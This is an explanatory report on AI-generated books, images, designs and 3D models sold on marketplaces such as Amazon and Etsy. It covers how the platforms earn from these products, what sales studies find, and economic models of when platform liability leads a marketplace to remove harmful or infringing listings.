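# Selling machine-generated products: marketplace incentives and legal duties in the United States and the European Union

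## What is a machine-generated product, and how does a marketplace earn from it?

Online marketplaces such as Amazon and Etsy let outside sellers offer goods and keep part of what buyers pay. Since ChatGPT made text generators popular in late 2022, sellers have used generative AI to make many of those goods, including biographies, children's books, wall art, T-shirt designs and models for video games. Many of these products break no law, but others copy a protected work or mislead the buyer, and a few are crimes to sell. A marketplace that earns from a sale has a reason to leave the item up, though it may also want to remove it if bad goods drive buyers away. US and EU law add further pressures.

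### What counts as generated

A *generated product* is a good for which a generative AI system made all or most of what the buyer is paying for, such as text, an image, a design, a recording or a 3D model. Books get most of the press attention, but sellers offer other generated products too. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* that AI produced one in six of the models that sellers uploaded to CGTrader, a marketplace where architects and game designers buy 3D models.

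In September 2023, as Publishers Weekly reported at the time, Amazon introduced a distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted work for Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), the service through which anyone can sell a book in Amazon's store. Under Amazon's *Content Guidelines*, text, images and translations count as AI-generated if a tool created them, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Work counts as AI-assisted if the seller wrote or drew it and used a tool to refine it, check it or come up with ideas. Sellers must tell Amazon about AI-generated content but not about AI-assisted content.

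Amazon's test considers the origin of each part of a book, not how much of the whole was generated. A novelist who writes every word but generates the cover has to declare the cover, although her readers are paying for the text and the novel is an ordinary good. A machine translation of the same novel would be a generated product, since the translated text is what the foreign reader buys. Heavily rewritten machine drafts are harder to classify, because Amazon treats them as generated however much the seller changed, while a measure by share might not. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reports a study that measured by share and found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least 50% AI-generated.

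A generated picture in a listing does not make the product machine-generated. If a seller advertises a handmade chair with an AI image of a nicer chair, the chair is still handmade, and the problem is false advertising. For this reason, Etsy requires original photographs of the actual item in its *Listing Image Requirements*, but it allows mock-ups for designs that another firm prints onto a base item such as a shirt or mug. A shirt listing can therefore include both a generated design and a computer-made picture of a shirt that hasn't been printed yet, but only the design determines whether the shirt counts as a machine-generated product. In its Creativity Standards, Etsy accepts "seller-prompted AI creations", such as a custom portrait of the buyer's pet, as the seller's own designs if the listing discloses the AI. It does not allow sellers to offer bundles of prompts.

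### How the marketplace gets paid

A marketplace's most familiar source of income is the *commission*, the part of each sale price that it keeps. Etsy's *Fees & Payments Policy* sets it at 6.5% of the price, including shipping and gift wrapping. Amazon instead states the royalty it pays the seller. *eBook Royalties* lists rates of 35% and 70% of the list price, so Amazon keeps 65% or 30%, before small adjustments for tax and delivery. On a 99-cent ebook at the 35% rate, the seller gets 35 cents and Amazon gets 64.

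Etsy also charges 20 cents to list an item, whether or not it sells, and charges again every four months if the listing renews. A potter listing thirty bowls pays $6 at first, while a seller listing a thousand generated designs pays $200, or $600 over a year if the listings renew. Etsy's *Seller Policy* (2026) makes listing fees non-refundable, so Etsy keeps the money even if it later takes the listings down.

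Etsy earns more from a sale that comes through its advertising. It buys advertisements on search engines and social networks, and when a buyer clicks on one and orders from the advertised shop within 30 days, the shop owes Etsy 15% of the order. Once a shop's yearly sales reach $10,000, the rate falls to 12% and the shop can no longer opt out. A $20 print with free shipping earns Etsy $1.50 in listing fee and commission, and the 15% advertising fee raises that to $4.50.

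Kindle Unlimited subscribers can read as many of its books as they want, so there is no sale price on each book for Amazon to take a cut from. Sellers who enrol their ebooks in a programme called KDP Select share a fund. Amazon puts total author earnings from the programme at $67.0 million for June 2026. Each seller's part depends on their share of all the pages that subscribers read or listen to, according to an Amazon help page that calls the subscription Kindle+. If the size of the fund is fixed, the money for pages read in a generated book comes out of other authors' earnings and does not increase what Amazon pays out.

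In *print on demand*, a service makes and ships an item with the seller's uploaded design after a buyer orders it. KDP prints paperbacks this way, so Amazon is both manufacturer and shop. According to Amazon, the seller pays nothing upfront and holds no stock. Amazon's *Paperback Royalty* gives the example of a 333-page paperback priced at $15. The seller's 60% share is $9, but Amazon deducts $5 for printing, which leaves the seller $4. Amazon keeps the other $6 in addition to the printing charge.

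Amazon keeps a larger share of the price of cheaper books, because the royalty drops to 50% below $9.99. In another example from Amazon, a 300-page book costs $4.60 to print. At $9.99 the seller earns $1.39 a copy. At $9.98 the seller earns 39 cents, and Amazon receives about $1 more. Amazon also sets a minimum list price so that the royalty always covers the printing. For this book the minimum is $9.20, at which the seller would earn nothing and Amazon would still keep $4.60 beyond the printing charge.

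On Etsy, the printer is usually a separate firm, which Etsy calls a "production partner". Printify is one such firm. Its *What should I know about Etsy's Creative Standards policy?* tells sellers that AI art made from their own prompts and printed by a third party fits Etsy's categories. Printify earns money from making a shirt, and Etsy earns money from its sale.

A seller with no stock to pay for can afford to publish hundreds of titles that hardly anyone buys. *Into the rabbit hole*, a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, gives the example of Bill Johns, a retired cybersecurity consultant who used ChatGPT to publish 445 books on Amazon, nearly all within a year, on subjects from whiskey to bridges.

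### Four kinds of problem product

People object to particular machine-generated products for largely unrelated reasons, and who gets hurt depends on the reason. Being machine-generated is not in itself a fault.

Some products are *illegal*, meaning that the law forbids their sale on grounds other than intellectual property. Sexual images of children are the clearest example. The victim is the child depicted, and the buyer has no reason to ask for a refund because he received what he wanted.

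An *infringing* product uses a protected work, brand or character without the owner's permission. The same item would be lawful with a licence. The rights holder and sellers who paid for a licence bear the loss. The writer Sarah Kendzior (2026) says an AI-generated "biography" of her is really her own book, *The Last American Road Trip*, copied almost word for word and sold under the name of a person who does not exist. Amazon's guidelines put illegal and infringing books under one heading, but the law gives a marketplace different duties for each.

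*Deceptive* products misstate what they are, what they contain or who made them. In August 2023 the author and publishing consultant Jane Friedman wrote about books on sale at Amazon under her name that she had not written. A buyer of one of those books paid for Friedman's advice and did not get it. The books also hurt Friedman, who describes the damage as "reputational harm" in Michigan Public's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books on Amazon* (2024).

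Other cases are less clear. The American Scholar's *Who Is Blake Whiting?* looks into a historian who published 13 books in one week, on subjects as different as the Bronze Age collapse and a lost Silk Road city. He has no author biography or website. Pen names are legal and have long been used, but this one deceives buyers if they believe "Blake Whiting" is a scholar who has done the research.

Other products are *lawful but poor*. Indicator's *Amazon is selling hundreds of seemingly AI-generated biographies for children* counted 517 nonfiction children's books that seemed to be partly or wholly generated, with glaring errors on their front covers. Each buyer loses the price of a bad book. Rival sellers may lose more, since the new titles compete with theirs for readers. Rogelberg's report on the book trade is largely about human authors whose income is shrinking because of this competition.

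Two business school professors gathered data on 10 million Amazon books and discussed the results with Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*. In the passage of her article that FlowingData reproduces, they acknowledge that readers rated AI-assisted books lower than human-written ones, but they welcome the books because people were buying them, if modestly. Sales are a fair measure of whether the market is growing, but they don't account for buyers who regret the purchase or people who were never part of the sale.

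*Bystander harm* is harm to a person who is neither buyer nor seller. Friedman and Kendzior both suffered it. Any system that relies on customers to punish bad goods has trouble dealing with this harm, because a bystander has nothing to return and no purchases to withhold.

### Four examples

The table sets out four products that differ in kind, in victim and in the way they bring in money.

| Product | Kind | Who is harmed | How a marketplace would earn |
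|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised generated biography of a living person | Lawful but poor, sometimes deceptive | The person depicted, the buyer | Its share of each printed copy or ebook |
| Foraging guide with dangerous errors | Deceptive, or lawful but poor | The buyer and anyone who shares the meal | The same, plus subscription reading |
| Printed shirt with a generated image of a protected character | Infringing | The rights holder, licensed sellers | Listing fee, commission, perhaps an advertising fee |
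| Sexual deepfake made to order | Illegal | The person depicted | Commission on the order |

The biography is a real case. Hill learned in the summer of 2026 that Amazon was selling a biography of her, and wrote about it in "I Got Slopped". In the extract in NextDraft's *Expanding the Bio Sphere*, she describes 90 pages of facts that anyone could find online, mixed with remarks that would fit anybody, "like a horoscope spread over dozens of pages". The book dwells on her coffee-making ritual, although her husband makes the coffee. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Chi lo comprerebbe, oltre forse mia madre?* (2026) took its headline from her question about who would buy such a book, except perhaps her mother.

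In Kaspersky's retelling, the hardcover cost $26.99, and its named author, John Crane Miller, had a stock photograph for a portrait and no contact details. In a single week of 2025, he had published biographies of Hill and nine other American journalists. He claimed in the text to have read Hill's childhood diary. Hill left a comment on the book's page asking him to get in touch. Nobody replied, and soon afterwards every book under Miller's name disappeared. The seller may have withdrawn them, or Amazon may have removed them.

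Hill had little legal ground for complaint, because anyone may write a biography and Amazon accepts generated books. Literary Hub's *A bunch of fake Kathleen Hanna biographies were released* gives the same reasons for why one such book about the punk singer stayed on sale. The invented diary and doubtful author bring the biography of Hill somewhat closer to the deceptive kind. Kendzior's "biography" looks similar, but if it copies her book, as she says, it is infringing and she has a claim as the rights holder.

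However, a good claim is worth little against a seller like Miller. A *judgment-proof seller* cannot be made to pay for the harm, either because they lack the money or because nobody can find or sue them. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, told Michigan Public that by the time Amazon finds out about such publishers, "they've already made some money and they move on to something else".

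The other three products each raise a different problem. A foraging guide that labels a poisonous mushroom as edible is about as badly made as Hill's biography, but its errors can kill, and the buyer may be unable to spot them in time. The shirt's buyer knows exactly what he is getting and likes it, so the marketplace will get no warning from bad reviews or returns. The deepfake is a generated image or video showing a real person in a sexual act that never took place. It is sold the same way as Etsy's pet portraits, with a customer sending photographs and paying a seller to generate a picture, but the subject is a person who has not agreed.

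### Safe harbours and systemic-risk duties

When the seller is out of reach, the marketplace may be the only party left to pursue, and the law deals with it in two ways. A *safe harbour* is a rule that shields a platform from liability for what its users post or sell, so it helps determine who pays for the harm a particular item did. Some safe harbours have conditions, such as *notice and takedown*, under which the platform must remove an item after someone reports it as unlawful. A *systemic-risk duty* requires a platform to assess and reduce the risks that its service as a whole creates, whether or not anyone has complained about a given item. The EU imposes this duty on *very large online platforms*, which regulators have designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A marketplace could remove each dangerous foraging guide within an hour of a complaint and keep its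 safe harbour, but still breach the systemic-risk duty if it kept recommending new ones, provided that the duty covers dangerous books at all. A marketplace with an excellent risk assessment could also owe damages over a single shirt if it ignored a notice about it.

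## How much do generated products sell, and what do platforms gain?

A commission gives a marketplace a reason to keep generated products only if people buy them and would not otherwise have bought something else on the same site. Researchers now have good sales figures for ebooks and rougher ones for stock images and 3D models. They know much less about what buyers would have done without the generated products.

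### Ebooks

The most detailed sales figures come from *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly sampled 14,419 ebooks, nearly all self-published, in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. All went on sale at Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and none disclosed whether it contained AI text. A large publisher supplied daily sales up to June 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, a program that labels passages as human-written or not, and grouped the books by the share of passages flagged as not human-written.

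| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Over 50% (part of the row above) | 15.0% | 7.9% | 7.1% |

The figures cover any pre-orders and roughly the first 90 days on sale for each book. The study's main results use the 25% threshold, but the last row is closer to a generated product, meaning a book mostly written by a machine. On either measure, these books sell worse than average and are even rarer among the best sellers. Books with over 25% AI text make up only 10% of the top 5% by early sales.

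A few generated products sell very well. The highest-earning one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year. If those were all ordinary purchases at the 70% royalty rate, Amazon kept about $193,000. Some may have been Kindle Unlimited loans, which the sales data do not separate from purchases.

The share of the sample's sales from books with over 25% AI text grew from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. However, the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Older novels still sell, and hardly any contain AI text, so this share is lower across all fiction sales at Amazon.

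Between early 2023 and early 2026, quarterly revenue in the paper's sample rose to 8.9 times its starting level, but the number of titles with sales rose to 19.2 times. Revenue per selling title therefore fell by more than half. The same limit affects this comparison, because the sample began with a single quarter's new releases and added more each quarter without dropping any. If novels sell best when they are new, average revenue per title would have fallen as the sample aged, with or without AI.

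*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) examines new English-language ebooks in all 30 of Amazon's categories. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 before mid-2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through Pangram, an AI-text detector. The share with detected AI text was close to zero through 2022, then reached 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

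Reimers and Waldfogel find AI text in over half of recent ebooks, while Chakrabarty and colleagues find a substantial amount in a fifth. Most of the gap comes from which books each paper counted. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out any title that never rose above 1.5 millionth place in Amazon's sales ranking, which removed books with practically no sales. Reimers and Waldfogel kept such books, and most books with AI text attract very few readers. They also included travel and computing, where AI text is most common, while romance and mystery have relatively little. Their figure is also for 2025 alone, whereas the other is an average over more than three years.

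The share of books counted as AI-generated also depends on the threshold. Reimers and Waldfogel counted a book if its preview contained any detected AI text, a test that would raise Chakrabarty and colleagues' share from 20% to 37%. Checking only previews probably lowers the share, because it can miss generated chapters that follow a human-written opening. But it could also count a mostly human book as generated if the author used AI just for the introduction.

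Both papers' results depend on Pangram's accuracy. In the test results that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, it wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of machine texts. It also flagged almost no books from before ChatGPT, which is further good evidence that it seldom flags human writing. Still, if each passage has a 0.04% chance of a false flag, a human-written novel of 200 passages has about an 8% chance of getting at least one, which would move it into the "up to 25%" group. It would need more than 50 false flags to pass 25%, so the figures above that threshold are much more reliable.

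It is harder to rule out that Pangram misses AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel note that if AI accounts for all the growth in releases since 2022, the implied share of AI books is close to the share Pangram detects. This suggests that the overall share is about right, but there are too few bestsellers for errors among them to affect it. If successful authors rewrite their machine drafts more thoroughly, Pangram may miss the generated books that sell.

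### What readers gain

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much AI books add to *consumer surplus*, the value that buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Their estimates changed a great deal between versions. In January 2026, they put the possible long-run gain at "a quarter to a half". In the May revision, they estimated that AI books raised the surplus from new releases by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The latest abstract, under the new title *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain as modest and gives no percentage.

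The first version did not use AI detection. It compared the books of 2020–2022 with those of 2023–2025 and attributed the whole difference to AI, including any extra books that people wrote themselves. The upper figure also depended on releases staying at three times their old level. The revision estimates only how much readers would lose if the books with AI text disappeared from a single year's releases. The smaller figure is the better guide to what AI has added so far.

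Few people read most books that contain AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that such a book gets 61% fewer ratings than one without AI text, after adjusting for category and month of release. AI books were more than half of the titles released in 2025, but the paper's result for that year implies that they got roughly 12% of readers' use of those releases.

### Stock images and 3D models

Generated pictures have sold much better. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large platform that licenses stock images to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022, the platform announced that artists could sell generated images if they labelled them. It kept its ban on generated images of real brands because of copyright concerns.

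That exception gave the researchers a comparison group. They sorted about 3.3 million images into 1,841 small markets by search keyword, some for brands such as Starbucks and others for ordinary subjects such as tennis balls. They then measured how much more the unbranded markets changed than the branded ones after the new policy. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effects of anything that affected the whole platform equally, such as a general rise in demand for images. The estimates would be biased if buyers responded to the generated pictures by moving from branded markets to unbranded ones, but the researchers checked for such spillovers and found similar results.

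Their newest estimates appear in an abstract for the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). The number of new images rose by 136% and the number of active artists by 47%, while the number of artists working without AI fell by 29%. Total sales rose by 82%, but sales of images made without AI fell by 28%. In the 2025 version, the estimated rise in sales was 39%.

The researchers trained a model on earlier sales to predict from an image's content how likely it was to sell, and used that prediction as a measure of quality. Measured quality rose after the policy change, partly because the generated images scored well and partly because weaker artists left, so buyers did not seem to be settling for worse pictures. Individual images still became less likely to sell, because there were many more of them.

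CGTrader appears to have had the opposite experience. AI made 17.6% of the 3D models uploaded to the site between June 2025 and May 2026, but these models accounted for only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue, according to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026). These shares imply that AI models had few buyers even though they sold, on average, for around 40% of the price of other models.

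One likely reason is how buyers use the files. A blogger can see the whole image before licensing it, and then only has to put it on a page. A game designer has to open a 3D model and edit or animate it, and may find faults that the preview did not show. Faults matter even more in printing, because a model with gaps in its surface or at the wrong scale will not print properly. Only about 4% of CGTrader's 3D-printing customers said that generated models work well. Among its computer-graphics customers, 5% said the same, 7% used them only with heavy editing, and 20% had tried them and found them not good enough.

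Timing may be another reason. AI-generated models rose from about 1% to 3.5% of purchases at CGTrader within the year. Dalia Lasaite, the company's chief executive, told Rogelberg that buyers prefer models made by people, "at least at this point".

The contrast is also weaker than it looks. Goldberg and Lam measured sales of newly published images, whereas CGTrader compares a year's uploads with purchases from its whole catalogue of more than two million models, most of them older. CGTrader announced that supply grew by 18.5% over the year. If that refers to the whole catalogue, AI models uploaded that year made up only about 3% of it at the year's end, so a 2.6% share of purchases is close to what one would expect. The low prices and the survey answers are better evidence of buyers' reluctance than the comparison with uploads. CGTrader, which sells mostly human work, goes further, writing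 of "buyers refusing to pay".

### Additional or displaced

Suppose a reader buys a generated romance on Amazon for $4. If she would otherwise have bought nothing, Amazon gains its commission on the sale. If she would otherwise have bought another $4 romance there, Amazon gains nothing. Across a whole marketplace, the gain is the commission on what buyers spend on generated products, minus the commission on what they would otherwise have spent there.

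The next table shows this calculation for every $100 buyers now spend. The ebook column uses the books with over 25% AI text. The last row adjusts for generated products being cheaper than the goods they might replace.

| Change in buyers' total spending | Genre fiction at Amazon | 3D models at CGTrader |
|---|---|---|
| Every generated sale is additional | +$11.30 | +$1.10 |
| Every one displaces a sale at the same price | $0 | $0 |
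| Every one displaces a sale at the average price of other goods | –$0.90 | –$1.50 |

The marketplace gets only its commission on these amounts. If Amazon keeps 30%, it gains $3.39 in the first row, out of the $30 it earns in total. CGTrader's gain cannot exceed about 1% of its income. Its AI models are so cheap that it loses money on them if more than about two in five of their buyers would otherwise have bought an ordinary model.

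Platforms can gain from generated products even when these only replace other sales. Etsy collects listing fees on generated designs whether or not they add to total sales. Amazon can earn more from a cheaper ebook when it pays a lower royalty rate on it. It keeps about $1.29 from a $1.99 ebook at the 35% royalty, but $1.20 from a $3.99 ebook at the 70% royalty, so its income would rise slightly if a buyer switched to the cheaper book.

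Subscriptions limit what a platform earns from generated products. A Kindle Unlimited member who reads an extra generated novel pays nothing more, so Amazon gains only if the larger choice attracts or keeps subscribers. Yet generated books seem to compete best in genres where Kindle Unlimited is more common. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the lead in sales share held by books without AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more Kindle Unlimited titles. The image platform keeps 67% of the net price of each licensed image and pays the artist 33%, but it also sells monthly subscriptions with a set number of images. An 82% rise in the number of images sold therefore need not mean 82% more income, because some customers may have used more of an allowance they had already paid for.

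### Where the truth lies

The image study comes closest to measuring what share of generated-image sales are additional rather than replacements for other sales. On the newest estimates, a market that used to sell 100 new images a month now sells 182, with 72 made without AI and 110 generated. Of those 110 sales, 28 replaced sales of other images and 82, or about three-quarters, were additional. The 2025 estimates put the additional share between about 50% and 60%, depending on how one converts the regression results into percentages. Both sets of estimates are rough because they combine averages over many small markets and count images that sold at least once rather than revenue.

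A platform's additional sales may still displace someone else's. Some of the new image buyers may have come from rival sites. Amazon has fewer ebook customers to win from rivals because it already has over two-thirds of the world's ebook sales, according to an estimate that Reimers and Waldfogel cite.

The evidence on books conflicts. Reimers and Waldfogel found that people read human-written books about as much as before, which suggests that machine-generated books took few readers from them. Authors who were active before ChatGPT also released more books than before. But Reimers and Waldfogel infer readership from the number of ratings and, for recent books, project that number years ahead.

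Chakrabarty and colleagues have actual sales data, and they report a decline in revenue per book. To avoid the problem of an ageing sample, they compared launch revenue for books released in 2023 and in 2025. Revenue per book fell in six of eight genres, and among books with no AI text it fell in seven. The exception was the group that includes fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common, and where revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. This pattern is consistent with generated books taking sales from other books, but it doesn't prove it, because a genre's sales can rise for unrelated reasons. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell, although the amount of AI text was growing throughout. The data don't include sales of older books, so they can't show whether readers' total spending went up.

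The consumer-surplus estimate depends on an assumption about how many of the AI books' sales are additional. Its model includes a number between 0 and 1 for how readily readers swap one new book for another. Reimers and Waldfogel took 0.443 from their own 2021 study of the book trade, which predates ChatGPT. At that value, a little over half of the AI books' sales are additional, and the 2025 gain to readers is 7.23%. They also tried 0.25, which raises the additional share to about three-quarters and the gain to 9.8%, and 0.75, which lowers them to about a quarter and 3.2%.

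The evidence from software is more pessimistic. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that after AI coding tools spread, four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. This suggests that time spent on the new apps mostly replaced time on others. If spending followed use, the app stores gained little.

A platform can also gain while its artists lose. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime-style art, after the popular image generator NovelAI launched in October 2022. By November, AI had made about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics, which need characters to look the same from panel to panel. The paper therefore compared illustrators with comic artists. Relative to comic artists, illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1%,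 and those who linked to paid pages elsewhere cut theirs by 14.3%. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often.

Pixiv is free to browse and earns money from advertising, premium memberships and a 10% commission when artists sell subscriptions or take paid requests. Someone who looks at a generated picture instead of a drawn one still sees the advertisements. But if artists sell fewer subscriptions because they get less attention, Pixiv loses part of its commission. The study has no figures for Pixiv's income, so it does not show which effect is larger.

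On this evidence, most sales of generated stock images were probably additional, meaning the platform would not otherwise have made them. The additional share is probably lower in self-published fiction, because revenue per book has fallen even for authors who do not use AI, and Amazon has few rival stores to take readers from. If that share is between a quarter and a half, Amazon gains between about 85 cents and $1.70 on every $100 of sales in these genres, compared with $3.39 if every sale of a generated book were additional. This estimate excludes the cost of checking the books and the sales lost when readers buy less after a bad one. Those lost sales matter a great deal to whether removing generated books would be profitable.

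## When does a platform gain by removing products it earns from?

A marketplace that removes a product loses the commission on future sales, and it has usually spent money finding the product. Removal still pays if keeping the product would cost more, in damages or in lost business from disappointed buyers. Economists have modelled both kinds of loss, mostly for ordinary goods, and generative AI changes some of their assumptions.

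### Damages against fees

Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, consider a platform with two types of seller. Harmful sellers earn more per sale than safe ones, but their products cause harm more often. The platform charges both types the same fee per sale, and it can pay for screening to find harmful sellers and block them. Its profit, Π, is:

Π = (1−e)λ(p − θb·wp) + (1−λ)(p − θg·wp) − c(e)

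| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Screening effort: the chance that the platform finds and blocks a given harmful seller | The platform's choice |
| λ | Share of sellers who are harmful | 5% |
| p | Fee per sale | $3 |
| θb | Chance that a harmful ("bad") seller's product causes harm | 2% |
| θg | Chance that a safe ("good") seller's product causes harm | 0% |
| wp | Damages that the platform pays for each harm | Varies |
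| c(e) | Cost of screening, which climbs steeply as e nears 1 | Varies |

The first part of the equation is the income from harmful sellers who get past screening, and the second is the income from safe sellers. Screening changes only the first part and the cost of screening. Each blocked sale removes p − θb·wp from the platform's profit. The platform does no screening if that amount is positive, because blocking then loses money. If it is negative, the platform screens until the cost of a little more effort equals the losses it avoids, where c′(e) = λ(θb·wp − p). Hua and Spier assume that the first bit of screening costs almost nothing, so at a given fee, the platform does some screening whenever θb·wp is greater than p.

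If a platform earns a $3 fee on each sale and a harmful seller's product has a 2% chance of causing harm, the platform gains by removing the product only when its liability exceeds $150 per harm, because 2% of $150 is $3. At $100 per harm, it expects to pay $2 on each sale from a harmful seller and keeps $1, while at $200 it expects to pay $4 and loses $1. Suppose the platform handles a million sales a year, 50,000 of them from harmful sellers. At $200 per harm, catching one more percentage point of those 50,000 sales prevents 500 of them and saves $1 on each, so the platform would pay up to $500 a year for the improvement.

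A higher fee or a rarer harm raises the threshold. Amazon keeps $6 of a $15 paperback in addition to the printing charge. If the book is a foraging guide that poisons one buyer in 10,000, Amazon would have to expect damages of more than $60,000 per poisoning before it gained by removing the book. The share of harmful sellers, λ, affects how much screening is worth buying once liability exceeds the threshold, but not the threshold itself.

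If the platform raises its fee instead of screening sellers, it may drive out the safe ones first, because harmful sellers can have lower costs. Suppose a safe seller earns $3 per sale before the fee and a harmful seller earns $4. The safe seller leaves once the fee exceeds $3, but the harmful seller stays until it exceeds $4. If sellers must pay more than $50 for each harm they cause, a harmful seller's 2% risk of harm costs him more than his $1 advantage, and a high enough fee will remove him without screening. Hua and Spier find that platform liability is unnecessary if sellers can pay for all the harm they cause.

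The reason for considering platform liability is that some sellers are judgment-proof, meaning that injured buyers can't collect damages from them. Yasui's (2022) Japanese slides on platforms' liability for defective goods, *欠陥商品に対するプラットフォームの損害賠償責任に関する経済学的分析*, describe a California case in which a laptop battery exploded and badly burned its buyer. The seller on Amazon, "E-Life", turned out to be another name for an overseas company that never appeared in court, so the remaining question was whether Amazon had to pay.

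### When lost sales are enough

The equation so far assumes that the people at risk cannot refuse a harmful seller's offer, as when a social network shows them an advertisement, but shoppers can refuse. In an extension for retail platforms, Hua and Spier assume that buyers cannot tell which products are harmful but know the average risk and pay less because of it. The platform then has to accept a lower fee because sellers have less to share with it.

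Suppose each harm costs the victim $400 and nobody pays compensation. If 5% of sellers are harmful and 2% of their products cause harm, the expected harm averages 40 cents per sale. Buyers who take all of it into account pay 40 cents less, and the platform's fee falls from $3 to $2.60. If the platform could remove every harmful seller, it would lose 50,000 sales at $2.60 each, or $130,000, but would earn 40 cents more on each of the other 950,000 sales, or $380,000. Its net gain would be $250,000 before the cost of screening.

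If buyers bear all the harm from a product and can see how much screening the platform does, liability doesn't add to the platform's incentive to screen products. The platform loses the same amount from the harm whether it pays damages or accepts a lower fee.

In the model, δ is the share of the harm that buyers take into account. The harm they count has the same effect as liability in Hua and Spier's equations, so even without legal liability, the platform in the example starts to screen once buyers count more than $150 of each $400 harm, which is a δ above 37.5%. If the whole $400 falls on somebody else, δ is zero, so buyers pay the full price, and removing the harmful sellers costs the platform $150,000 a year and brings in nothing.

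When someone imitates an author's book, the author's loss does not lower the price buyers will pay for the imitation. Hua and Spier include owners of intellectual property among the outside victims whose losses buyers ignore. They conclude that where sellers can pay very little in damages, courts should make retail platforms bear some of the remaining harm only if much of it falls on bystanders, or if buyers are short-sighted about harm to themselves. This conclusion applies to platforms whose screening is visible to buyers.

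The case for liability is stronger if buyers cannot see the screening. Without liability, the platform then does no screening, even if buyers bear the entire harm, because it loses its fee on each sale it blocks. Buyers expect this and pay less, but the platform cannot raise the price by screening more, since buyers would not know that anything had changed.

Real marketplaces fall in between, since buyers learn from reviews and their own purchases. Hua and Spier point out that some buyers withhold bad reviews for fear of retaliation, and that sellers manipulate ratings or buy fake ones. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Should Be Held Partially Responsible for Third Party Sellers* (2019) argues that the need for trust puts only weak pressure on Amazon, because most of its users never notice the quality problems.

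Of the four kinds of product, reputation should therefore protect people best against those that are lawful but poor. A worthless $3.99 ebook costs its buyer more than the $1.20 or so that Amazon keeps, and the buyer discovers that it is worthless by reading it. Reputation works less well against dangerous foraging guides, because readers may notice the errors too late, and hardly at all against infringing shirts or sexual deepfakes, because their buyers are satisfied.

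Removing a product to please buyers sometimes happens to help other people too. A bad biography annoys both its readers and its subject, so a marketplace that removes it for the readers' sake also helps the subject. But a more readable imitation of an author's book would satisfy buyers and could take more sales from the original author. If generated books improve, reputation will probably protect readers better than it protects the writers those books copy.

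### When copies attract buyers

Some infringing products leave buyers better off, because they are cheaper than the original or force its price down. Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2026), in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, model a marketplace with such products. Innovators pay to develop something new. Imitators copy it at no cost, some of them lawfully and others by infringing the innovator's rights. Buyers know which product is the copy. The marketplace chooses its commission rate, τ, and its screening level, φ, which is the chance that it identifies an infringing copy and removes it. Its profit is:

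Π = τ · nI · nB · (πI + πC) − Ω(φ)

Here nI is the number of new products, nB is the number of buyers who use the marketplace, and Ω(φ) is the cost of screening. πI and πC are the innovator's and the copycat's expected earnings per product and buyer, before commission. Production costs are zero in the main model (and close to zero for ebooks and image files), so the commission is a share of total sales.

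When a marketplace removes a copy of a product, the innovator can charge more. Jeon and colleagues assume that one seller without competition earns more than two competitors together, so removing the copy raises the marketplace's income from each buyer. The higher earnings also encourage people to develop new products. But buyers lose the cheap version, and some stop visiting the marketplace.

In one of their simulations, an innovator alone earns 2 per buyer, while an innovator and a copycat earn 0.9 each. Suppose those figures are in dollars and a marketplace with 100 products and 1,000 buyers charges 10%. If every product has a copy, the marketplace earns 10% of 100 × 1,000 × $1.80, or $18,000. If removing all the copies attracts five more products but drives away 150 buyers, it earns 10% of 105 × 850 × $2, or $17,850, so it would choose not to screen even if screening were free.

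In the main model, the marketplace always does some screening if buyers stay whatever happens. Amazon is probably closer to this case in ebooks, where it has few large rivals.

With printed goods, a marketplace has another reason to tolerate copies. It takes a share of the revenue but the seller pays to make the item, so the marketplace wants lower prices and more sales than the seller would choose, and copies hold prices down. In the example that Jeon and colleagues calculate, the marketplace prefers to remove infringing copies only when production costs are low. When those costs are high, it prefers to keep the copies and charge a higher commission, although society would be better off without them.

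A marketplace has even less reason to act for a brand that does not sell there. Jeon and colleagues use the example of Louboutin, which sued Amazon over copies of its red-soled heels. Amazon had never sold Louboutin's originals, so it could earn commission on the copies without losing any on the real shoes. Jeon and colleagues also find that, under fairly mild assumptions, a marketplace screens less when a brand's customers are more loyal. By the same reasoning, a film studio that sells character shirts only in its own shop can expect little voluntary help from Etsy. An author whose book is on Amazon beside the copy can expect more help, because Amazon may lose a sale of the original for each copy it sells.

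None of this gives a marketplace a reason to keep deceptive products, because buyers in the model knowingly choose the copy and gain from it. A buyer deceived by a fake Jane Friedman book gains nothing from being able to buy it, so removing it should not drive buyers away.

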